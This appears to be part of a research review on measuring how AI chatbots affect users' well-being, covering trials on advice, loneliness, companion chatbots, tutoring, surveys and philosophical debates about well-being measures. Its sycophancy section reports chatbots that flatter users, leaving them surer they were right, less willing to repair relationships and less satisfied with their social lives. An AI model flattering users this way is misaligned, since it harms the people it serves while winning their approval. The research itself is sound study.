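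The nearest evidence is about accuracy rather than well-being. *ChatBench* turned 396 exam questions into 7,336 conversations between people and two language models. The models' accuracy when answering alone did not predict how accurate people were when using them. Support for someone's agency is much harder to mark than an exam answer, so it would be surprising if well-being scores predicted outcomes for users more reliably.

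Comparing the ten models would be a slow way to find out whether scores predict users' outcomes. With only ten models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, even if researchers knew exactly how each model's users had fared. The models also differ in many ways besides the behaviour being scored.

A better test of a criterion would be to change one behaviour in a single model. HumaneBench shows that instructions alone can shift a model's scores. A school could give all its pupils the same study assistant, but instruct it to ask half of them for an attempt before helping. The judge should score the version that asks for an attempt higher for learning. If the pupils who used that version do no better than the others in a test without the assistant, the criterion is a poor proxy for learning, however consistently the judge applies it.

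## Measuring changes in people, and why measures disagree

Researchers have run several randomised trials, like the one suggested for the school's study assistant, on chatbots that give advice, keep people company or teach. In many of them, whether the chatbot helped depends on which measure we look at, and sometimes on when the researchers took it.

### Advice that people follow

Most people who get personal advice from a chatbot seem to act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control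 group, who had also received some suggestions. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

A developer who counted followed advice as a benefit would consider this result a success. But the researchers also combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to their starting scores (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), indistinguishable from zero. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better.

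Without the control group, two results would have been easy to misread. About 6–8% of people got noticeably more depressed or anxious between the first session and the follow-up, but the rate was about the same in every group, so it isn't evidence of harm. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up, but the same gap was 0.17 among people who had only talked about hobbies, so it isn't good evidence of a benefit. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Nobody assigned people at random to follow the advice, so the trial can't show whether following it made them feel better.

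Luettgau and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of discussing a problem, so everyone in their trial talked to a chatbot. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether talking to GPT-4o is better than not talking to it.

### Loneliness before and after

The same gap matters more in an often-cited trial on loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to type or speak, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. By the end, they were less lonely but also socialised less with other people. Both changes were tiny, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain them, since every group used a chatbot.

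An earlier experiment shows that a before-and-after comparison can overstate an effect. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot over a week. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, probably because of the repeated surveys. On most days the chatbot users were still less lonely after their session than the control group, so the chatbot seems to have had some effect. Comparing only the chatbot users' loneliness on the first and last days would have attributed the whole fall to the chatbot.

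Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

Among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those using a voice were less lonely than those who typed. This comparison can mislead because the voice also affected how long people talked, with averages of 6.2 minutes a day for the more expressive voice and 4.4 minutes for text. Longer use was associated with more loneliness, and holding time constant removes any effect the voice had by keeping people talking. It also compares different kinds of people, because someone who types for six minutes a day is probably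 keener on chatting than someone who speaks for six. Comparing everyone who was given a voice with everyone who was given text, without adjusting for time, would show the overall effect of offering a voice.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

For a companion chatbot, the most tempting measures are whether people enjoy it and whether they come back, but these can diverge. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that produces relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, confiding and showing an interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

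In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. People who had used the warm versions also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future, but they did not find those versions more helpful.

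Their health didn't improve either. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, the difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). For loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a benefit much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Over the month, about 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less but want it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version rather than a cold one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. The pattern may be a sign of dependence, but it is not enough to diagnose it.

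Even the measures of attachment disagreed. At the end, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. A moderately warm version got goodbyes most often, but the coldest version also got many, so on average people said goodbye to warm and cold chatbots about equally often. People who said goodbye to the coldest version were much more likely to feel worse afterwards, so a company that counted every goodbye as a sign of affection would have misread some of them.

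These results all compare warm chatbots with cold ones. To see what a month of use does, the researchers ran a separate study for comparison, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. They didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so they treat comparisons between them as only suggestive.

### Flattery and other people

A chatbot can also affect people who never use it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight turns, those who had talked to the sycophantic one were more convinced that they were in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies about 9% higher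 in quality (a figure from the 2025 preprint of the same work) and were more inclined to use it again.

Thumbs-up ratings would therefore favour the sycophantic chatbot, while asking people whether they intend to make up with a friend would favour the non-sycophantic one. The second measure has weaknesses too, because it records what people intended straight after one chat, not whether they apologised. The researchers also heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

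Two further experiments with 1,605 people addressed that by using imaginary disputes in which an online crowd had judged the participant to be in the wrong. Willingness to repair the relationship fell more, by 1.3 and 1.0 points. But here the non-sycophantic reply sided with the crowd, so part of the difference may come from people responding to criticism rather than to flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. The main trial, with 1,364 people, also included a chatbot that challenged users and a group with no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship.

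After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood than users of the neutral one and found the conversation more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions over the three weeks, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral chatbot did, so counting hours with friends would not have revealed the difference.

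The finding about satisfaction with social interactions is plausible and worrying, but it needs another trial. The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure. Of their four registered main outcomes, three barely differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above the average person. The fourth was the gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the chatbot, which the sycophantic chatbot narrowed by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale.

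The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, whereas the researchers tracked social satisfaction during the three weeks. As Ruan and colleagues note, the reported estimates mainly compare sycophantic with neutral AI. We therefore know that the sycophantic chatbot did worse than the neutral one on social satisfaction, but not whether either did worse than having no chatbot.

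However, when 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

### Learning with and without the tutor in the room

Tutoring should be easier to judge, because a test can show what a pupil has learned. The result still depends on whether the pupil has the tutor's help during the test. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but worse on a later exam. They scored 17% lower than students who had never used it, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI.

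The practice score measured what a student could do with GPT-4, and the exam measured what the student could do alone. A school that has promised lasting understanding has to use the exam. A developer of office software could reasonably give more weight to the practice score, because adults will have an assistant at work too.

Other trials have found gains. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini's tutoring mode in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and teachers set the tasks and led a discussion afterwards. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile.

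The estimate is less precise than you would expect from the number of pupils. If the study had randomly assigned each of the 1,763 pupils separately, the 95% margin of error would have been about 0.09 standard deviations. The actual margin was 0.23, because the study assigned only 48 whole classes, and pupils in the same class share a teacher. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a negligible 0.03 to a remarkable 0.49.

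The average also obscures the fact that pupils who started ahead gained more. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting level. If 0.26 is the gain for an average pupil, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, and one who started one standard deviation above gained about 0.45. The program would therefore disappoint a school that wanted to help pupils who had fallen behind, even if another school would call it a success.

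Google and Fab AI also express the result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This is the same result as the gain of ten percentile places, though it sounds far more impressive. The comparison is with ordinary lessons, so the gain includes the effects of shared devices, pair work and a new lesson structure as well as Gemini.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports smaller gains from a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in mathematics were assigned to use Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving away answers. Being assigned to this group raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without AI. One likely reason is that pupils seldom used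 the tutor and rarely discussed mathematics with it when they did. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for keen students, but "most students don't use it that way."

The same trial has been reported in quite different ways. The abstract also gives 0.14 standard deviations as the implied effect of a full year of active participation. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, calls this "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. EdWorkingPapers, the series that published the study, lists a news article that reported no learning gains. The smaller figure estimates the effect of giving pupils the program, which is the choice a school district faces. The larger one estimates what would happen if pupils used it as intended, which a district can't simply decide.

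Percentages can mislead in a similar way. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which human tutors encouraged younger children to use an AI reading program, raising engagement by 71–80%. But children in the comparison group who used the program at all averaged only two to five minutes a week, and the tutors added one to four minutes.

The trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee differ in length, software and much else, so they can't show why the gain was larger in Sierra Leone. The way pupils used the tutor may partly explain it. In Sierra Leone the teacher put the tutor into the lesson, and 69% of pupils used it for at least the 12 hours requested, whereas in Tennessee pupils had to choose to ask it something. A developer who wants to repeat the Sierra Leone result should probably consider what teachers do with the program as carefully as the model.

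### Why 79% is not an effect

Surveys give much more positive results. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026*, which surveyed 1,025 Americans, 79% reported that AI had a positive influence on their life overall, 64% at work and 67% in their personal life. About 4% reported a negative influence in each case.

A trial estimates an effect by comparing people who have a system with similar people who don't. The survey asks each person to make that comparison in their head, by imagining the past few years of their life without AI. Prati and Senik found that people don't reliably remember even their real past, and tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved. Someone who feels better because they got a better job last year may also give AI some of the credit.

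The trials show how such answers can mislead. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, people who followed advice rated its value about 1 point higher on a 5-point scale than people who didn't, and this was equally true of advice about hobbies. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people found sycophantic conversations more helpful, but those who had them became less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot. Both groups honestly reported how the conversations felt, but they couldn't observe how they would have fared otherwise.

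A percentage also doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. Suppose that 79 people in 100 gain 0.1 points of life satisfaction from AI, 4 lose 3 points and the rest are unaffected. The gains add up to 7.9 points and the losses to 12, so the group is worse off overall, although positive answers outnumber negative ones by almost 20 to 1.

None of this means AI made those people's lives worse. The 79% is good evidence that most of those surveyed think AI has been good for them, which matters in itself if well-being depends partly on how people judge their own lives. A developer could also ask the 4% what went wrong and measure that in a trial.

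### Designing a trial that can settle the question

The table lists the results side by side. "Higher" and "lower" are relative to the comparison group unless the table says otherwise.

| System | Measure | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o giving personal advice | Share of people who followed advice | 2–3 weeks | Higher than after a chat about hobbies |
| GPT-4o giving personal advice | Combined well-being score | Straight after | Slightly lower |
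| GPT-4o giving personal advice | Combined well-being score | 2–3 weeks | No difference |
| ChatGPT used daily | Loneliness, compared with the start | 4 weeks | Slightly lower, cause unknown |
| Warm chatbot | How engaging it is | First session | 11 points higher than a cold one |
| Warm chatbot | How engaging it is | Twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Warm chatbot | Emotional and social health | 4 weeks | No difference |
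| Sycophantic chatbot | Quality of replies | Straight after | Higher |
| Sycophantic chatbot | Willingness to repair a relationship | Straight after | Lower |
| Sycophantic chatbot | Satisfaction with social interactions | Over 3 weeks | Lower than with a neutral one |
| Unrestricted GPT-4 for students | Practice score | During use | Higher |
| Unrestricted GPT-4 for students | Exam score | Later | 17% lower |
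| Gemini in teacher-led lessons | Mathematics test | End of 8 weeks | 0.26 SD higher |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Mathematics achievement | One school year | 0.06–0.08 SD higher |
| AI reading program with a human tutor present | Weekly use | During the trials | 1–4 minutes higher |
| AI in general | Self-reported influence on life | No fixed period | 79% positive, but not an estimate of effect |

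To show that a system benefits people, a trial needs a comparison group without it. The benefit statement should determine what that group does instead. For the companion chatbot, this is a weekly call from a volunteer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with playing games. The comparison group has to answer the same questions on the same days as everyone else, including the weekly questions, or the results that turn out to matter will have no comparison. A developer choosing between two versions can add a group for each, but a trial with only those groups can't show that either version is worth having. The main analysis should include everyone assigned to the system, whether they used it or not.

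The trial also needs a delayed follow-up. *Position* argues that single-session tests miss harms that build up gradually, such as regret and over-reliance. Benefits can fade too. In Sierra Leone, lessons with Gemini ended on 5 December 2025 and data collection ended on 10 December, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. The test was therefore too early to show whether pupils would still remember what they had learned by the summer. A follow-up for an AI tutor should test pupils without the tutor. For an AI companion, it might come some weeks after people lose access, to find out whether they have kept up any new friendships. People drop out while they wait, so researchers have to budget for reminders and payments. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for two to three weeks, but six months would be much harder.

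Finally, the developer should name one main measure before the trial, along with the date and method of analysis. Otherwise, with a dozen measures to choose from, someone could call nearly every system in the table a success or a failure. An unexpected harm on a secondary measure is still a good reason to delay a launch.

It is also a good reason to run another trial with that measure as the main outcome. If sycophancy lowers satisfaction with other people by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial would need about 392 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of chatbot users did not complete all 12 sessions. If a new trial lost people at that rate, it would have to recruit about 465 per group, or roughly 1,400 people across sycophantic, neutral and no-chatbot groups. That is about the size of the original trial, so the main extra work would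 be giving the no-chatbot group the same surveys as everyone else.

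## What no single measure captures

Even a perfect trial measures only the outcomes the developer chose, so people's lives can get worse in other ways without the developer learning of it.

### Eight losses that a rising score can hide

Suppose an assistant chooses a user's meals, answers their emails and plans their weekends. Making decisions is tiring, so the user's daily stress falls from 6 out of 10 to 4. But they now make few choices of their own, and after a year they may struggle to explain why they live as they do. A developer who measured only stress would miss this loss of autonomy. Autonomy can also conflict with other benefits. A forum could connect people better by enrolling them in groups automatically, but they would have less say in which groups they joined. Van der Maden and colleagues raise this kind of trade-off about Reddit.

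Meaning can decline while people's moods improve. *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters* (Layard and De Neve, 2023) reproduces results from a study in which about 900 women in Texas recalled how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. Their positive feelings minus their negative feelings came to 3.6 for watching television and 3.0 for looking after their children. An assistant that planned people's days to maximise this score would replace childcare with television, although many parents would call raising their children one of the most worthwhile things they do.

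Competence fell in the experiment where students with unrestricted GPT-4 did better in practice and worse in the exam. Character could suffer in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot drafts people's apologies, and the recipients rate them as more sincere than before. The senders get less practice at admitting fault and may become worse at it. Asking the senders whether they are good people would not help much to detect this, because people can feel that wrong conduct is worthwhile, as Layard and De Neve point out the Nazis did.

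Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night after a breakup may feel better supported, while their friends hear from them less and eventually stop calling. VanderWeele and Teubner also worry that such chatbots create unrealistic expectations of how much sympathy a friend or partner can give. Asking whether the person feels supported might not reveal either problem until they need practical help, such as with moving house.

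People who don't use a system, or who lose their jobs because of it, are easy to leave out of a survey. Suppose a firm has 100 programmers. Half rate their job satisfaction at 8 and half at 5, so the average is 6.5. The firm buys a coding assistant and dismisses 30 of those who gave a 5. The average among those who remain is 7.1, although nobody is any happier.

An average also does not show who gains. According to Layard and De Neve, one in six people worldwide rate their lives at 3 or below on a scale of 0 to 10, and one in six at 8 or above. Suppose an assistant raises the top group's ratings by 0.3 points and lowers the bottom group's by 0.1, because it replaces the clerks who used to help them. The world average rises by 0.03 points, while the gap between the two groups widens by 0.4.

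The last omission is how a life changes over time. Imagine someone who wants to retrain as a nurse. If they do, their satisfaction over the next five years will be 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. An assistant trained on the current year's satisfaction persuades them to keep their comfortable job, and their ratings are 8, 7, 6.5, 6 and 5.5. Keeping the job gives a higher average, 6.6 compared with 6, but many people would rather have the life that improves. A strict hedonist would choose the life with the higher total.

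VanderWeele and Teubner observe that many of AI's potential benefits are means to other things, while many of the threats are to ends in themselves, such as relationships. This may be part of the reason scores so often look good, since time saved and tasks completed are easy to count.

Developers could detect most of these losses by adding measures, such as direct tests of competence or surveys of the programmers who left. It is harder to know what to do when people sincerely say they are satisfied but there is still reason to think something is wrong.

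### Satisfaction after lowered hopes

Suppose a council replaces its benefits advisers with a chatbot that often fails to help. In the first month, users rate their satisfaction at 5 out of 10. A year later the chatbot is no better, but the rating has risen to 7 because users no longer expect anyone to solve their problems. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people have adjusted to fit what seems possible.

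*The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by Ingrid Robeyns, distinguishes Jon Elster's, Sen's and Nussbaum's objections to relying on adaptive preferences. Elster was concerned with how the preferences form. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. People, rich or poor, can adapt in this way unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Sen was concerned that people's reports of their happiness can conceal deprivation. A person who is hungry, ill and homeless may still rate their happiness highly if they have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum uses the term "adaptive preferences" for cases where people don't want the capabilities on her list because of injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*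 (2001), she argues that some existing preferences are therefore a bad basis for social policy.

Some evidence suggests that disadvantage affects what people choose. Tania Burchardt studied people born in Britain in 1970 and found that, among 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. A careers assistant that gave such teenagers the jobs they asked for might receive excellent ratings while leaving this pattern unchanged. But David Clark, reviewing evidence from poorer countries, found only limited support for the idea that people widely adapt to disadvantage.

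Observers can also easily see adaptive preferences where there are none. Serene Khader warns that they may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. For example, a teenager who leaves school to support a sick parent may still have high hopes but lack money. Giving up an unreachable goal can also be wise. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would disregard adaptive preferences entirely.

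Consulting people does not automatically solve the problem, because a group with low hopes may leave an achievable benefit off its list of indicators. Khader proposes discussing the suspected preference with the people who hold it and looking for a way forward together. For example, the council could show users what a good adviser would have done and then ask them to rate the chatbot again.

### The experience machine

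Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives you any experiences you like, casts doubt on measures of feeling even when people have high hopes and report their feelings accurately. If only feelings mattered, people should want to plug in. But when Dan Weijers tested the thought experiment, 84% preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Supporters of the argument say the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.

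Hedonists and their allies have offered other explanations. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. People also tend to prefer whatever they already have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave, and far fewer chose reality. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to reduce this bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half their life in a machine, and 55% chose the machine.

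These experiments weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't show that hedonism is true. Nearly half the participants still chose reality for the stranger, even though it meant less pleasure.

Other philosophers removed the choice and compared two lives that feel identical. In Shelly Kagan's example, one businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another has exactly the same experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. Most people feel that the first life is better, although a hedonist must call them equal. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply to comparisons of this kind that moral judgements distort our answers. A life in the real world helps others, unlike a life in a machine, so we may be admiring the first life rather than judging it better for the person living it. That reply seems good for the machine but weaker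 for the two businessmen, who could do the same amount of good. Hedonists can also say that, since nobody can be certain hedonism is true, it is rational to prefer the life with real love in it when the pleasure is equal. Such a preference gives up no pleasure, so it is little evidence against hedonism.

Someone who wrongly believes that a companion chatbot loves them is in a similar position to the businessman. They may feel just as a loved person feels, and asking about their mood could not reveal the difference. A developer doesn't have to refute hedonism before worrying about this, because many users would not want to be deceived, and the developer can ask them.

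### Poor measurement or several different goods

When well-being scores don't match how well people's lives are going, the reason may be that well-being is one thing our instruments measure badly, or that it is several things with no common unit. If it is one thing, averaging several measures can give a sensible estimate, as averaging the readings of two thermometers does for a room's temperature. If it is several things, the average would be meaningless even if every measure were accurate, like the average of a temperature and a humidity reading.

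The correlation between the two questions gives limited evidence about which explanation is right. If both measure the same quantity with independent random errors, their correlation should be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Layard and De Neve cite a study in which people answered the same questions two weeks apart. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.55 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for feelings (positive minus negative). Under the first explanation, life satisfaction and feelings should therefore correlate with each other at about √(0.55 × 0.64) = 0.59. A much lower figure would count against that explanation, though a lasting bias in one question could also produce it. A figure near 0.59 would not prove the explanation, because two separate goods can rise and fall together, as health and friendship often do.

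### The case for one measure

The strongest argument for a single measure is that people have to make decisions. Suppose policy A is better for health and policy B is better for friendship. Layard and De Neve argue that choosing between them coherently requires a single objective. A weighted index doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose the weights, and Layard and De Neve think only a single objective can determine those. The objective they propose is how people feel about their lives, which they measure mainly by life satisfaction.

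According to What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Measuring Wellbeing Series* (2020), a single measure of well-being should mean something to decision-makers, summarise each person's quality of life, be valid and well researched, and be something that policy can change. The paper concludes that life satisfaction comes closest. Layard and De Neve add that life satisfaction is democratic, because each person decides how much health, work or family matters when rating their own life. Using it would also make developers more accountable, since a company that had to report the same measure as its rivals could not choose whichever one made its product look best.

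Defenders of life satisfaction think that longer lists confuse well-being with its causes. In *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues make this objection to VanderWeele and Byron Johnson's flourishing index, because they see health, money and relationships as causes of how people feel. Layard and De Neve likewise treat virtue as something that makes the virtuous person and others happier but is not part of well-being.

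Life satisfaction handles the earlier examples better than stress, mood or job satisfaction. If the developer surveyed everyone affected for several years, life satisfaction scores would probably reflect the lost friendships and lost jobs. But they would not distinguish Kagan's two businessmen. If the deceived one is worse off, friendship is part of well-being as well as a cause of it, so calling it only a cause assumes an answer to the disputed question.

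The argument from coherence also doesn't show that there was a single quantity to measure before a person made judgements about health and friendship. Anyone who can rank a set of options consistently can give the options numbers that match the ranking, but those numbers only record the person's judgements.

### The case for several measures

Sen has long favoured assessing well-being along several dimensions. In 2009 he, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi outlined a measure of national well-being, which the John Templeton Foundation describes as having many dimensions and including people's own assessments. On this view, a measure of well-being should include life satisfaction but not rely on it alone.

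In *Well-Being and Pluralism*, Mitchell and Alexandrova defend conceptual pluralism, the view that there are several concepts of well-being, each appropriate in different contexts. This goes further than what they call constitutive pluralism, the view, already accepted by many philosophers, that well-being is one overall condition made up of several parts, such as achievement, friendship and self-respect. Under conceptual pluralism, a hospice nurse who says that a patient is doing well may mean something quite different from a careers adviser who says it about a client, and both can be right.

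Mitchell and Alexandrova also argue that measuring life satisfaction is democratic in at most a very limited sense. People answering the question can't discuss what well-being means to them, or reject the idea of rating life as if it were a product. Mitchell and Alexandrova suspect that researchers favour the question largely because it is short and already appears in large surveys. They accept that a science based on it would be better than none, but point out that those are rarely the only options.

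The best argument for using several measures may be that researchers can check them against each other. Nobody has a perfect measure of well-being to compare a questionnaire with, so researchers judge the questionnaire partly by whether its results fit those of other measures. If everyone measured only life satisfaction, researchers would lose much of their ability to discover that measure's faults.

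Pluralism's main weakness is that it can excuse almost any choice. Kashdan, in *Our Solution to Managing an Absurd 196 Dimensions of Well-Being*, complains that researchers invent new scales and ignore everyone else's. He and his colleagues asked 122 experts from 11 disciplines which dimensions belong in positive mental health, and Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists identify 19 core dimensions of positive mental health* that the resulting list has 19. That is more manageable than 196 but still long enough for a company to find something that improved. Mitchell and Alexandrova expect responsible researchers to explain which sense of well-being they are using. A developer has to give that explanation before it has results.

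Pluralists seem right that life satisfaction is not enough, but they haven't shown that developers should stop asking about it. An unexplained fall in reported satisfaction would be worth investigating whatever the developer's theory of well-being.

### Disagreement about the list

Measuring several aspects of well-being still leaves room for disagreement about which aspects to include and what each one means. Gloo, the company behind the Flourishing AI Benchmark, showed how much these choices can matter by having its judge models score replies against Christian criteria. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on the same 807 questions using both the general and the Christian criteria.

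| Dimension | General criteria | Christian criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 80 | 75 |
| Overall | 78 | 61 |

The models' ranking also changed. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 tied for first under the general criteria with 85, but each scored 63 under the Christian criteria, where a Qwen3 model came first with 70.

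The two sets of criteria also conflict on questions that aren't about faith. When a user says a close friend has hurt them badly, a typical reply recommends a journal and perhaps a therapist, and says that letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives. This reply does well on the general test, but the Christian judge marks it down for treating forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a moral duty. A better reply under the Christian criteria cites the Bible and suggests prayer. When a successful but unhappy user asks how to find a purpose, the typical reply tells them to reflect on their own values, but under the Christian criteria it should tell them that purpose comes from God.

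Skytland and colleagues describe the models' usual approach as "procedural secularism", in which they avoid theological commitments, put individual autonomy first and rely on therapeutic language. They are right that this approach is not neutral, and they acknowledge that models can produce Christian content on request. But the lower scores largely result from the test's design, because the judge rewards Christian answers to questions that don't ask for them. To find out how well the models serve Christian users, one could tell each model that the user is a Christian and run the test again.

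Other traditions would change the list. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) contrast the Confucian emphasis on harmony and obligation with Buddhist accounts of flourishing as liberation from craving. The Buddhist view makes adaptive preferences harder to diagnose. A poor person who says they want nothing more may have given up hope or may have achieved what their tradition recommends, and a satisfaction score can't distinguish the two. A more culturally diverse research sample may also change the list. Kuba Krys's team expects one to add components of well-being and make happiness less prominent, according to National Geographic's *The problem with ‘happiness’*.

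### Aims that users choose

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, define positive alignment as developing AI that actively supports flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative. Their definition lets users and communities decide what flourishing means for them, instead of trying to settle on one list. They argue that optimising for a single proxy such as happiness or productivity could distort the lives it is supposed to improve, because a good life may include struggle and moral conflict.

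The proposal distinguishes guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that somebody else imposes. One user might authorise an assistant to hold them to a long-term plan when they are tempted to abandon it, while another might want an assistant that only follows instructions. Developers would also let communities adapt a shared model to their own values, under the oversight of many institutions rather than one company. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a partial precedent, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to help write principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and performed equally well on standard tests.

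This would let a Christian user have a Christian assistant without giving one to everybody. It works less well when a community and its members disagree. A teenager in a strict religious school may want different guidance from what the school has chosen, and someone has to decide whose aims count. The developer must also choose the default settings. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that no choice of values is neutral and that some people will find any choice harmful. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't show that people with such assistants live better.

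Letting users set the aims also changes what a developer can measure. One option in the paper is to check whether an assistant helps someone finish a task and learn to do it alone later. A developer could also ask each user for a goal at the start and record their progress six months later. But a teenager who has given up on university may set an easy goal and reach it, so the developer should also ask all users the same few questions about their lives and find out which options they had ruled out before they chose a goal.

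## Combining several measures

A developer who asks users several questions about their lives may find that one system does better than another on some questions and worse on others. Suppose two study assistants have scores out of 100 for understanding, exam marks and calmness about mathematics. System A scores 90, 90 and 30, and system B scores 68 on all three. The table shows the results of applying four common rules for choosing between them.

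| Rule | What goes in | Result for A and B | Decision | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (equal weights) | Scores and a weight for each | 70 against 68 | Choose A | A high score can make up for any loss |
| Geometric mean | Scores with a meaningful zero | 62.4 against 68 | Choose B | One score near zero can swamp the rest |
| Floors with one target | A minimum for some measures and one measure to maximise | A is below a floor of 40 for calmness | Choose B | Improvements above a floor count for nothing |
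| Dashboard with no total | Separate scores | A leads on two measures, B on one | None until somebody weighs the scores | The reader's unstated weights decide |

### What each rule allows people to trade

Choosing a rule means judging which losses can be made up for by gains elsewhere. With equal weights, one extra point for marks makes up for one lost point of calmness, however anxious the pupils already are. A would beat B on the average as long as its calmness score stayed above 24. The result also depends on the weights. If calmness has weight *w* and the other two measures share the rest equally, A scores 90 − 60*w* and B still scores 68. B therefore wins once *w* exceeds 0.37, only slightly more than the equal weight of one third.

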